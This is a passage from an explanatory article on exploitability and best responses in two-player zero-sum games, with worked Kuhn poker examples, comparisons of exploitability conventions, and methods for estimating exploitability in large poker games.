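# Exploitability of learned policies in two-player zero-sum games, and how adversarial training reduces it

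## Zero-sum games, learned policies and the rules of Kuhn poker

Exploitability measures how badly a strategy does against the opponent best suited to beat it. The idea comes from game theory. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward, use it to test programs that play against an opponent. A winning record is a poor test of such a program, because it can beat every opponent it met in training and still lose badly to a new one trained only to beat it. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by including such opponents in training. Most of the game theory behind both ideas dates from 1928 to 1953, and a three-card poker game is enough to illustrate it.

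### Zero-sum games and their value

A two-player game is zero-sum if whatever one player wins, the other loses. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, the two players' scores always add up to zero. A policy (game theorists say "strategy") is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the player can distinguish. Rock-paper-scissors has one situation and three actions, so a policy is three probabilities. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, while a randomised policy may pick different actions.

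Randomising matters because an opponent who knows a deterministic policy can usually beat it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper. A weaker preference for rock still loses, but more slowly. If a player chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, gaining an average of 0.1 points a round. Only choosing each move a third of the time prevents such losses, because every reply then averages zero.

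The game value is the average result for one player when both play optimally. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, describe it as an amount that one player can guarantee as an expected gain, and the other as a maximum expected loss, even if each knows the other's policy. That such an amount exists is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Write V(π₁, π₂) for player 1's average result when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. In the form that MathWorld's *Minimax Theorem* gives for finite games, the theorem is then

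max over π₁ of min over π₂ of V(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of V(π₁, π₂) = v

where v is the game value. On the left, player 1 commits to a policy first and player 2 picks the most damaging reply. On the right, player 2 commits first. If only deterministic policies were allowed in rock-paper-scissors, whoever committed first would lose, so the left side would be −1 and the right side +1. With randomised policies both sides are 0, and committing first costs nothing.

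A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against one fixed opponent policy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that an equilibrium exists in every game with finitely many players who each have finitely many deterministic policies. He also noted that, for two-player zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to the minimax theorem, and that all equilibria of such a game give the players the same expected results, which need not be true in other games. A player in a two-player zero-sum game can therefore use their policy from any equilibrium and secure at least the game value in expectation against any opponent.

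Low exploitability makes a policy safe but doesn't guarantee large winnings. An equilibrium policy does little to take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time averages zero even against someone who always plays rock. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) measured this in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. Against a wildly aggressive opponent, an almost exact equilibrium policy won 0.018 big blinds a hand (the big blind is poker's standard unit of betting), while a model trained to adapt to its opponent won 0.839. When the opponent played the equilibrium, the same model did 0.05 worse than the equilibrium policy.

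### Learning a policy by playing

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a reward (in a zero-sum game, its score) and adjusts its policy to make actions that led to good results more likely. The policy is usually a neural network whose parameters determine the probability of each action. A policy gradient method plays a batch of games, uses them to estimate how to change each parameter to raise the average reward, and takes a small step in that direction. Roughly, each step makes an action more likely in proportion to how much the reward that followed it exceeded the expected reward.

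Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used policy gradient method. It updates the policy several times on each batch of games. To keep the policy close to the one that produced the batch, it removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends PPO as one of two default methods to try before writing a custom one. It also cites an experiment in which PPO worked just as well without the limit on probability changes, so some of PPO's success probably comes from other implementation details.

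In self-play, the policy's opponent is a current or past copy of itself, or a partner learning at the same time. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared generic policy gradients in self-play with specialised methods built on game-theoretic algorithms. Over 7,000 training runs on five large games, the specialised methods failed to outperform the generic ones. Many researchers had built specialised methods because they believed that plain self-play fails in games with hidden information. Given these results, PPO in self-play is a serious baseline for any method meant to produce safer policies.

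When the opponent's policy is fixed, a game is an ordinary one-player learning problem with the opponent as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) stresses in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this equivalence fails once the opponent is learning too. Each policy then trains against an opponent that keeps changing, and the two can end up cycling through the same strategies.

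Much of the theory of such training concerns Markov games, also called stochastic games, which the players play over a series of states that both of them see. In each state both choose an action and receive a reward, and the state and the two actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, use this model for attacks on trained policies. A player's result is the expected value of

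r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Lloyd Shapley introduced the two-player zero-sum version in 1953 and proved that it has a value. Mertens and Neyman, in *Stochastic games have a value*, later proved the same for endless games without discounting, provided the states and actions are finite in number.

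When both players move at once, they may still need to randomise even if they can see the whole state. Michael Littman tested this in 1994 on a simplified game of soccer, and the economics survey summarises his results. Q-learning, a method that scores each action and always picks the highest-scoring one, produced a deterministic policy that won none of its games against a challenger trying to beat it. A variant that computed a randomised minimax policy in each state won 37.5% of its games.

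### The rules of Kuhn poker

Poker players do not see the whole state of the game, because each holds a hidden card. A player's policy can therefore depend only on the information set, which is the set of game positions the player cannot tell apart. Full poker has too many information sets to work through by hand, so the mathematician Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), reduced the game to one he could solve completely.

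The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and receives one card, and the third card stays unseen. Player 1 either checks, which means declining to bet, or bets one chip. A player who faces a bet either folds, giving up the pot, or calls, matching the bet. Nobody can raise. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The betting can take five courses:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Result |
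|---|---|---|---|
| checks | checks | | higher card wins 1 |
| checks | bets | folds | player 2 wins 1 |
| checks | bets | calls | higher card wins 2 |
| bets | folds | | player 1 wins 1 |
| bets | calls | | higher card wins 2 |

With six possible deals, that makes thirty possible hands.

A player knows only their own card and the betting so far. If player 1 holds a queen before the first move, player 2 could hold a jack or a king, and those two positions form one information set. Player 1 has three information sets at the start, one for each card, and three more after checking and facing a bet. Player 2 has three after a check and three after a bet. Each of these twelve information sets has two actions, so a complete policy for either player consists of six probabilities. Garrido-Merchán counts 2⁶ = 64 deterministic policies for each player. Kuhn lists only 27 for player 1, because he doesn't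 specify what player 1 would do after checking with a card that the policy bets at the start.

### The equilibria

Several of the twelve decisions are easy. Nobody should call a bet with the jack, which cannot win a showdown, or fold the king, which cannot lose one. Player 1 should also check the queen. If player 1 bets it, the king calls and the jack folds. Checking and then calling loses just as much to the king, and it leaves the jack free to bluff, that is, to bet in the hope that a better card folds. Player 2 gains nothing by betting the queen after a check either, since only the king would call. Kuhn solved for the remaining choices. Here are the probabilities of putting in a chip at each of the twelve information sets:

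| Card | Player 1 bets at the start | Player 1 calls after checking | Player 2 bets after a check | Player 2 calls a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | a | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | a + 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| King | 3a | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Player 1 may choose any a between 0 and 1/3, and this determines the other entries in player 1's policy. Kuhn used the king's betting rate, which is 3a in this table, as the free parameter. Player 2 has only one equilibrium policy. Player 1 has a choice because of the size of the bet. When Kuhn made the bet smaller than the ante, he found a single equilibrium, in which player 1 always bets the king. When the bet is twice the ante, player 1 has a single optimal policy, which involves no bluffing or randomising.

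The link between the jack and the king comes from player 2's decision with the queen. Suppose player 1 always bets the king and bets the jack with probability b. Player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet. Before the bet, the jack and the king were equally likely, so now the chance of a jack is b/(1 + b) and the chance of a king is 1/(1 + b). Folding loses the ante, for a result of −1. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, which averages (2b − 2)/(1 + b). Calling is better when

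(2b − 2)/(1 + b) > −1, or 2b − 2 > −1 − b, or b > 1/3.

At b = 1/3, player 1 holds the king in three of every four bets, and player 2 loses one chip on average with a queen, whether calling or folding. If player 1 bluffs more than this, player 2 can call with every queen and the bluffs lose money. If player 1 bluffs less, player 2 can fold every queen and player 1 gains nothing extra by betting the king. When player 1 bets the king only with probability k, the same calculation gives a threshold of b = k/3, which is why the table lists a and 3a.

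Player 2's calling rate with the queen follows in the same way from player 1's decision with the jack. Checking the jack loses 1. Betting it loses 2 if player 2 has the king. If player 2 has the queen and calls with probability c, betting returns (1 − c) − 2c = 1 − 3c on average. The king and queen are equally likely, so betting and checking have the same expected value when the average of −2 and 1 − 3c is −1, which gives c = 1/3.

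The game value is −1/18 of a chip per hand for player 1. This is quickest to verify at a = 0, where player 1 always checks first. With the jack, player 1 loses 1 chip in both deals. With the queen, player 1 calls a bet a third of the time, losing 4/3 on average to the king and winning 2/3 on average from the jack. With the king, player 1 wins 1 from the queen and 4/3 on average from the jack, because player 2 bluffs with the jack a third of the time and then loses 2. The six results sum to −1/3, and dividing by the six equally likely deals gives −1/18. Kuhn thought it plausible that the disadvantage came from having to act first.

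### Why so small a game is useful

Kuhn poker can be solved exactly. A computer can find the best response to a fixed policy by trying all 64 deterministic replies, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does. Randomised replies need no separate check, because their results are averages over deterministic ones and cannot exceed the best of them. A researcher can then compare a trained policy's worst result with −1/18. In a larger game, the only evidence available may be the policy's record against its training partners.

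*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an exact best response requires a pass through the full game tree. The computation therefore grows quickly with the size of the game. It is feasible for Leduc hold'em, which has 936 information sets, and for two-player liar's dice with one die each, which has 24,576, but not for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶¹ states.

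Researchers still train agents on Kuhn poker for this reason. For example, *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) uses it to evaluate poker agents trained with PPO and self-play. If a method leaves a policy easy to beat in Kuhn poker, neither the size of the game nor inexact measurement can explain the failure. Good results are weaker evidence, since a policy made of six probabilities avoids most of what makes large games hard.

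## What exploitability measures, worked out in Kuhn poker

The exploitability of a policy is how much more it loses than an optimal policy would when each faces the opponent best suited to beat it. As before, V(π₁, π₂) is player 1's average result and v is the game value. Player 2's best response makes V(π₁, π₂) as small as possible, so the exploitability of π₁ is

v − min over π₂ of V(π₁, π₂).

For a player 2 policy π₂, exploitability is max_{π₁} V(π₁, π₂) − v. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) uses this definition to compare poker programs. Exploitability is never negative, because player 1 can guarantee at least v, and it is zero only for an optimal policy. A policy can have several best responses, but they all achieve the same value, so any of them can be used in the calculation.

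### One policy against three opponents

Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker bets only with the king, checks the jack and the queen, and folds to any bet. This king-only policy never bluffs and never risks a second chip on a card that could lose. Here are its average results in each of the six deals against three different opponents:

| Player 1's card, player 2's card | Never bets, always calls | Equilibrium player 2 | Best response |
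|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, queen | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Jack, king | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Queen, jack | +1 | +1/3 | −1 |
| Queen, king | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| King, jack | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| King, queen | +2 | +4/3 | +1 |
| Sum | +2 | −1/3 | −2 |
| Average (sum divided by 6) | +1/3 | −1/18 | −1/3 |

The first opponent is a very weak player who calls whenever player 1 bets the king and never bets against the queen. The equilibrium opponent bets the jack a third of the time after a check, and player 1 then folds the queen. Player 1 therefore averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 with the queen against the jack. This opponent also calls a bet with the queen a third of the time, so player 1 averages 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3 with the king against the queen.

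The third opponent bets after every check and folds to every bet. Player 1 bets only the king and always folds after checking, so this opponent wins one chip in each of the four deals where Player 1 holds the jack or queen and loses one chip in each of the two where Player 1 holds the king. Player 1 therefore averages −1/3 of a chip per hand, compared with the game value of −1/18, so the exploitability of the king-only policy is −1/18 − (−1/3) = 5/18 of a chip per hand.

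Against the equilibrium opponent, though, the king-only policy gets the game value, which is the most any policy can get. The equilibrium probabilities leave player 1 indifferent at several decisions, so player 2 cannot punish a bad choice at any of them. Player 1 could bet every jack, check every king and fold every queen to a bet, and would still lose only 1/18 per hand. An equilibrium opponent punishes some mistakes, such as calling with the jack, but getting the game value against one doesn't prove that a policy is robust. Murgoci and colleagues use this test to check that agents trained to profit from weak opponents have stayed sound, and it could miss flaws like these.

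### Working backwards to a best response

A computer finds a best response by working backward from the ends of the game. At each information set, it weights each possible hidden card by how likely that card is, given the deal and the opponent's earlier actions. Johanson and colleagues call these weights reach probabilities. For each action, the program multiplies the result against each hidden card by that card's weight and adds up the products. It keeps the action with the highest total and carries that total back to the previous decision.

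For example, suppose player 2 holds the jack and player 1 has checked. Player 1 was equally likely to receive the queen or the king, with probability 1/6 for each of these deals. The king-only policy always checks the queen and never checks the king, so the weights are 1/6 and 0. If player 2 bets, the queen folds, which contributes +1/6. If player 2 checks, the queen wins, which contributes −1/6. Player 2 should therefore bet. The same calculation at all six of player 2's information sets gives these totals, counted as player 2's winnings:

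| Player 2's situation | Weights of player 1's cards | Bet or call | Check or fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, after a check | queen 1/6, king 0 | +1/6 | −1/6 |
| Queen, after a check | jack 1/6, king 0 | +1/6 | +1/6 |
| King, after a check | jack 1/6, queen 1/6 | +2/6 | +2/6 |
| Jack, facing a bet | queen 0, king 1/6 | −2/6 | −1/6 |
| Queen, facing a bet | jack 0, king 1/6 | −2/6 | −1/6 |
| King, facing a bet | jack 0, queen 0 | 0 | 0 |

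Adding the larger figure in each row gives 1/6 + 1/6 + 2/6 − 1/6 − 1/6 + 0 = 1/3, the same result as before. Two of the ties mean player 2 doesn't have to bet the queen or the king after a check. The profit comes from bluffing with every jack and folding every queen to a bet.

Player 1 may act twice, so finding its best response means working backward from its last decision. Suppose player 1 holds the queen against the equilibrium player 2, has checked, and now faces a bet. Player 2 bets the jack a third of the time and the king always, so the weights are 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18 for the jack and 1/6 = 3/18 for the king. Folding gives −1/18 − 3/18 = −4/18, and calling gives 2/18 − 6/18, which is also −4/18. Adding 2/18 for the hands in which player 2 checks the jack and loses the showdown makes checking the queen worth −2/18. This is better than betting it, which makes the jack fold and the king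 call, for 3/18 − 6/18 = −3/18. The jack's best total is −6/18 and the king's is +7/18. The totals for the three cards sum to −1/18, as they must if player 2's policy is optimal.

The program must choose one action for each information set. If it chose separately for each hidden card, its policy would require seeing the opponent's hand, and the calculated exploitability would be too high. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) restrict their search in *Approximate Exploitability* for this reason.

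Johanson and colleagues estimated that this procedure would take ten years for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, even at three billion states a second. They cut this to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72. The main saving came from grouping states by the information that both players share. Within a group, the opponent's reach probabilities are the same whatever cards the responder holds, so the program can compute them once and reuse them. More recently, Rudolph and colleagues wrote exact calculations that take roughly 30 to 90 seconds for five games with millions of information sets each.

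### Five figures for the same policy

Researchers define exploitability differently, so figures from different papers are often not comparable. Liu and colleagues define it as the worst-case loss, −min V(π₁, π₂), without subtracting the game value. Under this definition, the king-only policy has an exploitability of 1/3.

The lowest possible score is then minus the game value. An optimal player 1 in Kuhn poker scores 1/18, and an optimal player 2 scores −1/18. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which of two policies is safer, but it does change how large an improvement looks. If training reduced player 1's worst-case loss from 1/3 to 1/9, the loss would fall by two thirds, but the avoidable part would fall from 5/18 to 1/18, or by 80%. The difference is larger in 3×3 Dark Hex, one of the five games that Rudolph and colleagues analysed. In this board game with hidden moves, the first player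 can always force a win, so every policy for the second player has a worst-case loss of 1 and an exploitability of 0 once we subtract the game value.

Johanson et al. and Caen et al. both subtract the game's value, which gives 5/18 for the king-only policy. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot et al., 2019) instead measures how much the opponent would gain by switching from their current policy to a best response. If the opponent currently plays the equilibrium, they win 1/18 and could win 1/3, a gain of 5/18. If they currently never bet and always call, they lose 1/3 and would gain 2/3 by switching. Under this convention, the same policy's score therefore depends on the opponent's current policy.

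NashConv is the sum of what both players could gain by switching to a best response while the other player's policy stays the same:

NashConv(π₁, π₂) = [max over π₁′ of V(π₁′, π₂) − V(π₁, π₂)] + [V(π₁, π₂) − min over π₂′ of V(π₁, π₂′)].

NashConv adds what each player could gain by switching to a best response. The pair's current result cancels in this sum, leaving the difference between the two best-response results. The calculation therefore doesn't need the game value, which nobody knows in large games. When the king-only policy plays the equilibrium player 2, player 1 could gain nothing and player 2 could gain 5/18, so NashConv is 5/18. Lockhart and colleagues use NashConv, as does *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025), a paper on search in simultaneous-move games that also calls it the Nash gap.

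Many papers divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for games, does this, and so do Timbers and colleagues and Rudolph and colleagues. In the example, this gives 5/36. Halving makes sense for a program that plays both seats equally often. Suppose the program uses the king-only policy as player 1 and the equilibrium policy as player 2. Against a worst-case opponent, it loses 1/3 in the first seat and wins 1/18 in the second, an average loss of 5/36 per hand. Johanson and colleagues use the same average for whole poker programs, and Caen and colleagues report their figures this way.

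| Convention | Partner plays the equilibrium | Partner never bets, always calls | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/18 |
| Loss relative to the game value | 5/18 | 5/18 | 0 |
| Opponent's gain from switching | 5/18 | 2/3 | 0 |
| NashConv | 5/18 | 2/3 | 0 |
| NashConv halved | 5/36 | 1/3 | 0 |

NashConv rises to 2/3 in the second column because the partner's policy is also poor. A best response to it wins 1/3 for player 1, which is 7/18 above the game value, and adding the victim's loss of 5/18 gives 2/3. A high NashConv can therefore come mostly from one of the two policies. The loss relative to the game value is the clearest measure of a victim's policy alone. From here on, exploitability means this loss unless noted otherwise.

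### Win rates, ratings and regret

A win rate depends on the opponents. In Littman's soccer experiment, the deterministic policy won 26.1% of its games against a hand-built opponent but lost every game to its challenger, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. A win rate also leaves out the size of each win. The king-only policy wins half its hands against the opponent who never bets, but it makes a third of a chip per hand because its two wins with the king are worth double.

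Poker tournaments provide good evidence that programs with similar match results can differ widely in exploitability. Johanson and colleagues computed exact exploitability for programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand. For scale, a strong professional aims to win at least 50. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, had an exploitability of 300. Hyperborean.IRO lost to Rockhopper by only 3 (±2) but had an exploitability of 135, while PULPO lost to it by 9 and had an exploitability of 399. *DeepStack* (2017) reports a similar case in no-limit hold'em, where Act1 and Slumbot were within 20 units of each other in direct play but differed by 1,300 in estimated exploitability. That estimate is a lower bound for each program, so the true difference could be smaller, which makes this weaker evidence than the exact 2010 figures.

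Even a match against a nearly optimal opponent can understate how exploitable a policy is. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent on Leduc hold'em with A2C, a policy gradient method, and played it against an approximate equilibrium policy. The agent lost 0.72 per game. Its NashConv was 4.78, or 2.39 per game after halving, so a best response would have won over three times as much. A uniformly random policy had a slightly lower NashConv of 4.74.

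The Elo system, best known from chess, gives each player a rating based on match results, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a match between them. These predictions fail when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In a league of four rock-paper-scissors players, one always plays rock, one always plays paper, one always plays scissors, and the fourth chooses uniformly at random. Each of the first three beats one rival, loses to another and averages a draw with the fourth. The fourth averages a draw with everyone. All four should get the same rating, although the first three have an exploitability of 1 and the fourth has an exploitability of 0. If a second paper player joins, rock's rating falls while its exploitability stays the same.

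Regret is also easy to confuse with exploitability. It measures how much more the best single policy would have earned than the player did over a series of games against the same opponents. The king-only policy has zero expected regret against both the equilibrium player 2 and the opponent who never bets, because it is a best response to each of them, but its exploitability is 5/18. Conversely, a rock-paper-scissors player who randomises equally has an exploitability of 0, but an average regret of 1 point per round against someone who always plays rock, since paper would have won every time.

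When both players learn, their average regrets add up to the NashConv of their average policies. Let u be player 1's average result over a training run, and let π̄₁ and π̄₂ be the averages of the policies each player used (picking one of the past policies at random before each game has the same effect). Player 1's average regret is max over π₁ of V(π₁, π̄₂), minus u. Player 2's is u minus min over π₂ of V(π̄₁, π₂). Adding the two cancels u and leaves the NashConv of π̄₁ and π̄₂. If both players' average regret goes to zero, their average policies therefore approach an equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues describe this as a key result behind counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard way to solve poker-like games. The result does not guarantee that the final policy of a training run also approaches an equilibrium.

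### Cases that test the measure

Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the largest possible in rock-paper-scissors, which seems right for a policy with such an obvious weakness. But the measure can be crude when the worst result is simply a loss. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. The best opponent for each program beats it every time, so the two have the same exploitability, even though the first is much better at chess. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training it takes to learn the winning line.

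A policy that gives up every hand can even be less exploitable than one that plays on. In limit hold'em, a program that always folds loses only its compulsory bets, which average 0.75 big blinds per hand. Johanson and colleagues found that always calling has an exploitability of about 1.163 big blinds per hand, and always raising about 3.698. Always folding has the smallest worst-case loss of the three, but it loses to every opponent who doesn't fold first.

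Policies that depart from equilibrium to profit from weak opponents are a harder case, because the departure may be sensible. Against the opponent who never bets, the equilibrium policies for player 1 earn 2a/3 per hand, where a is the probability of betting the jack. The best of them, at a = 1/3, earns 2/9. The king-only policy earns 1/3, which is 1/9 more. Against the opponent who bluffs with every jack and folds every queen to a bet, the king-only policy does 5/18 worse than that equilibrium policy. If the opponent is the weak one with probability p and the exploiting one otherwise, the king-only policy is better on average when

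p/9 > 5(1 − p)/18, or p > 5/7.

A player who is at least 72% sure of facing the weak opponent should choose the more exploitable policy. Exploitability measures the size of the risk, but deciding whether to take it requires other information, such as how likely the player is to face the weak opponent.

Trying to take advantage of weak opponents doesn't always raise exploitability. The poker program Polaris, which played humans in 2008, included a component computed as if every win paid 7% extra, to make it more aggressive. Johanson and colleagues measured this component's exploitability in the real game at 227, against 235 for the component computed with normal payoffs. The Polaris components were equilibria of a simplified version of hold'em. The researchers call the result surprising and suggest that the higher payoff may have masked some errors from the simplification.

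In games with three players, the measure loses much of its meaning. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player whose choice differs from the other two pays each of them a chip. When all three choose at random, everyone averages zero and nobody gains by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium with a NashConv of zero. But if two players always choose heads, the third, still choosing at random, differs half the time and loses an average of 1 chip per round. The equilibrium policy no longer guarantees an average of zero, because two opponents can change at once.

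Three-player Kuhn poker, which uses four cards, has a family of equilibria in which player 2 always averages −1/48 per hand but can shift winnings between the other two players. Player 2 alone can therefore reduce player 1's winnings without changing its own average. NashConv still measures how far the players are from an equilibrium here, but a low value doesn't protect any player from the others' choices.

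### Whether low exploitability is the right goal

The main argument for minimising exploitability in two-player zero-sum games is that future opponents are unknown. Rudolph and colleagues note that a policy can maximise its expected result only against a particular opponent or a known mixture of them, and the right mixture may be impractical to find or may not exist. A policy with zero exploitability at least ties any opponent on average if it plays each seat half the time. They add that in complex games, policies with low but nonzero exploitability also tend to win reliably in practice. This tendency is an empirical generalisation, and the poker results above show that it has exceptions.

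The usual objection to exploitability is that real opponents seldom play a best response. Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, argue that exploitability doesn't account for how likely the worst case is. They cite evidence that a less exploitable policy can do worse in one-on-one play against a variety of opponents. PULPO, for example, was highly exploitable but won the 2010 event that rewarded total winnings against the other entrants. Johanson and colleagues also doubted that anyone who didn't know the complete policy in advance could win the full 135 units per hand from the least exploitable program they measured.

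Davis and colleagues proposed replacing the perfect opponent with a response function, which specifies how an opponent would reply to each policy. A policy's score is its result against that reply. They proved that standard regret-minimising algorithms can learn the best policy against such an opponent, and tested this in Leduc hold'em against opponents that chose their moves by tree search. The score is more realistic if the response function is accurate, but against a stronger opponent the policy's only guarantee is its ordinary exploitability.

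The objection is stronger when the best response is harder to find. In hold'em, the best response involves an enormous number of decisions, so Johanson and colleagues' doubts are reasonable for an opponent with only a few thousand hands to learn from. The king-only policy is much easier to beat. Player 2 needs to change the equilibrium policy in just two places, and betting every jack after a check accounts for four fifths of the damage. An opponent would only have to notice that player 1 always folds after checking. An attacker who can play a fixed policy as often as they like can also train a second policy to beat it, without working out the weakness by reasoning.

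## Estimating exploitability when the best response is out of reach

Training an attacker against a fixed policy often finds a weakness, but not necessarily the worst one. Only an exact best response gives the true exploitability, and computing one generally requires a pass over the whole game. A policy's one serious mistake may lie in a branch that ordinary play almost never reaches, and it can't be inferred from the rest of the game. In Kuhn poker, a search that skipped the branch where player 2 bets after a check would miss that the king-only policy always folds there.

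### How far exact computation reaches

An exact calculation needs the action probabilities of the victim, the policy being tested, at every information set. If the victim is a neural network, that means running the network once per information set. The calculation also needs the payoff at every possible end of the game. In limit hold'em, a player can hold up to 1,326 hands at the same public point in the game. Johanson and colleagues estimate that grouping states by shared information made the calculation about 110 times faster. They also made the showdown calculation 7.7 times faster by ranking all the hands by strength and going through the list once instead of comparing every pair.

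Calculations of this kind allowed researchers to measure progress towards an unexploitable limit hold'em program. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) announced that the two-player game was "essentially weakly solved". Their program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.000986 big blinds per game. The word "essentially" allows for this remaining exploitability, which is too small for a person to detect in a lifetime of play. The least exploitable program that Johanson and colleagues measured from the 2010 competition could lose 0.135 big blinds per game, over 130 times as much as Cepheus. Computing Cepheus's policy took about 900 processor-years, and storing it takes about 11 terabytes.

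Few researchers can work at that scale, and for years most of them reported exact figures only for tiny games such as Leduc hold'em. To compare training algorithms, Rudolph and colleagues built tools that handle games between these sizes. They used five games, a version of liar's dice and four board games with hidden moves, each with between 6 and 27 million information sets. The board games have 19 to 29 billion states. An exact calculation usually takes 30 to 90 seconds, but on one 24-core processor, computing best responses took 11 seconds for liar's dice and 47 for the slowest board games. The standard OpenSpiel routine ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 gigabytes.

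Most of the saving comes from a compact way of writing down policies, called the sequence form. It lists every sequence of actions that a player can take, together with what they observe along the way, and gives each sequence the product of the player's own probabilities. If x and y are the resulting lists for the two players, player 1's average result is

xᵀAy

where the matrix A holds the payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of chance events. With y fixed, the program computes Ay once. Each entry then gives the value of one of player 1's sequences, and a single backward pass over player 1's information sets picks the best action at each. This representation is about a thousand times smaller than the game tree. The matrix would still take up too much memory, so the program generates its entries as it needs them. For the board games, it also divides the work among processors according to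 the 81 possible pairs of opening moves. In liar's dice, all the bids are public and the dice rolls are independent, which allows a further shortcut similar to the one for poker.

These methods depend on the structure of particular games, and no comparable shortcut makes it feasible to compute a best response in no-limit hold'em or in Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions.

### Freezing the victim

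Against a fixed victim, the attacker faces an ordinary one-player learning problem, and an optimal solution to that problem is exactly a best response. In a large game, the attacker will usually fall short of it. Suppose the victim plays π₁ and training produces an attacker π̂₂. Then

v − V(π₁, π̂₂) ≤ v − min over π₂ of V(π₁, π₂).

The estimate can't exceed the true exploitability, because no attacker can push the victim's expected payoff below its minimum. If the game value is unknown, researchers can train one attacker for each seat and add up their average winnings, which gives a lower bound on NashConv.

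The bound can be very loose. Here are the estimates that four different attackers would give for the king-only policy in Kuhn poker:

| Attacker's policy as player 2 | Attacker's winnings per hand | Estimated exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Never bets, folds to every bet | 0 | −1/18 |
| Equilibrium | 1/18 | 0 |
| Equilibrium, except that it bets every jack after a check | 5/18 | 4/18 |
| Bets after every check, folds to every bet | 6/18 | 5/18 |

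The victim is the same in every row. Exploitability is never negative, so the first figure obviously reflects a bad attacker. The second is more dangerous because a tester could take it as evidence of a perfect policy. A tester can't tell from a low estimate alone whether the victim is robust or the attacker is weak.

### Local best response in poker

Local best response is an attacker for poker that needs little compute and no training. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, designed it for two-player no-limit hold'em. It needs the victim's action probabilities but not its cards.

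As in an exact calculation, the attacker weights each hand the victim could hold by the probability that the victim would have acted as it did with that hand. Rescaling the weights to sum to one (Bayes' rule) gives the exact distribution of the victim's hidden cards.

To choose an action, the attacker looks one step ahead and supposes that nobody will bet again afterwards. Let w be its chance of winning the showdown and c the number of chips it needs to call. Folding counts as zero, and calling (or checking, if c is zero) is worth

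w × pot − (1 − w) × c.

If the attacker bets a chips more, the victim folds with some probability f. If the victim stays in, it tends to have better cards, so the attacker's chance of winning changes to w′. The bet is worth

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + a) − (1 − w′) × (c + a)].

Suppose the pot is 10 chips, there is nothing to call and w is 0.4. Checking is worth 4 chips. If a bet of 10 makes the victim fold half the time and w′ is 0.3, betting is worth 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5, so the attacker bets. The attacker repeats this calculation at every turn, and its average winnings over many hands are the estimate of exploitability.

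Lisý and Bowling tried this on four programs from the annual poker competition, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016. Each was exploitable for more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, while a program that folded every hand would lose only 0.75. Yet the top three programs of 2016 had differed by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand in their matches against each other.

The estimates varied widely with the attack's settings. The table compares results against Slumbot, the 2016 runner-up, and an experimental program that distinguished every possible hand but whose strategy covered only pot-sized and all-in bets. When the attacker searched only in the last two betting rounds, it checked or called in the first two.

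| Attacker's options | Rounds with search | Won from Slumbot | Won from the experimental program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | All four | 522 | −424 |
| 56 bet sizes | All four | 763 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes | Last two | 3,763 | 2,403 |
| Pot-sized or all-in bets | Last two | 4,020 | −536 |

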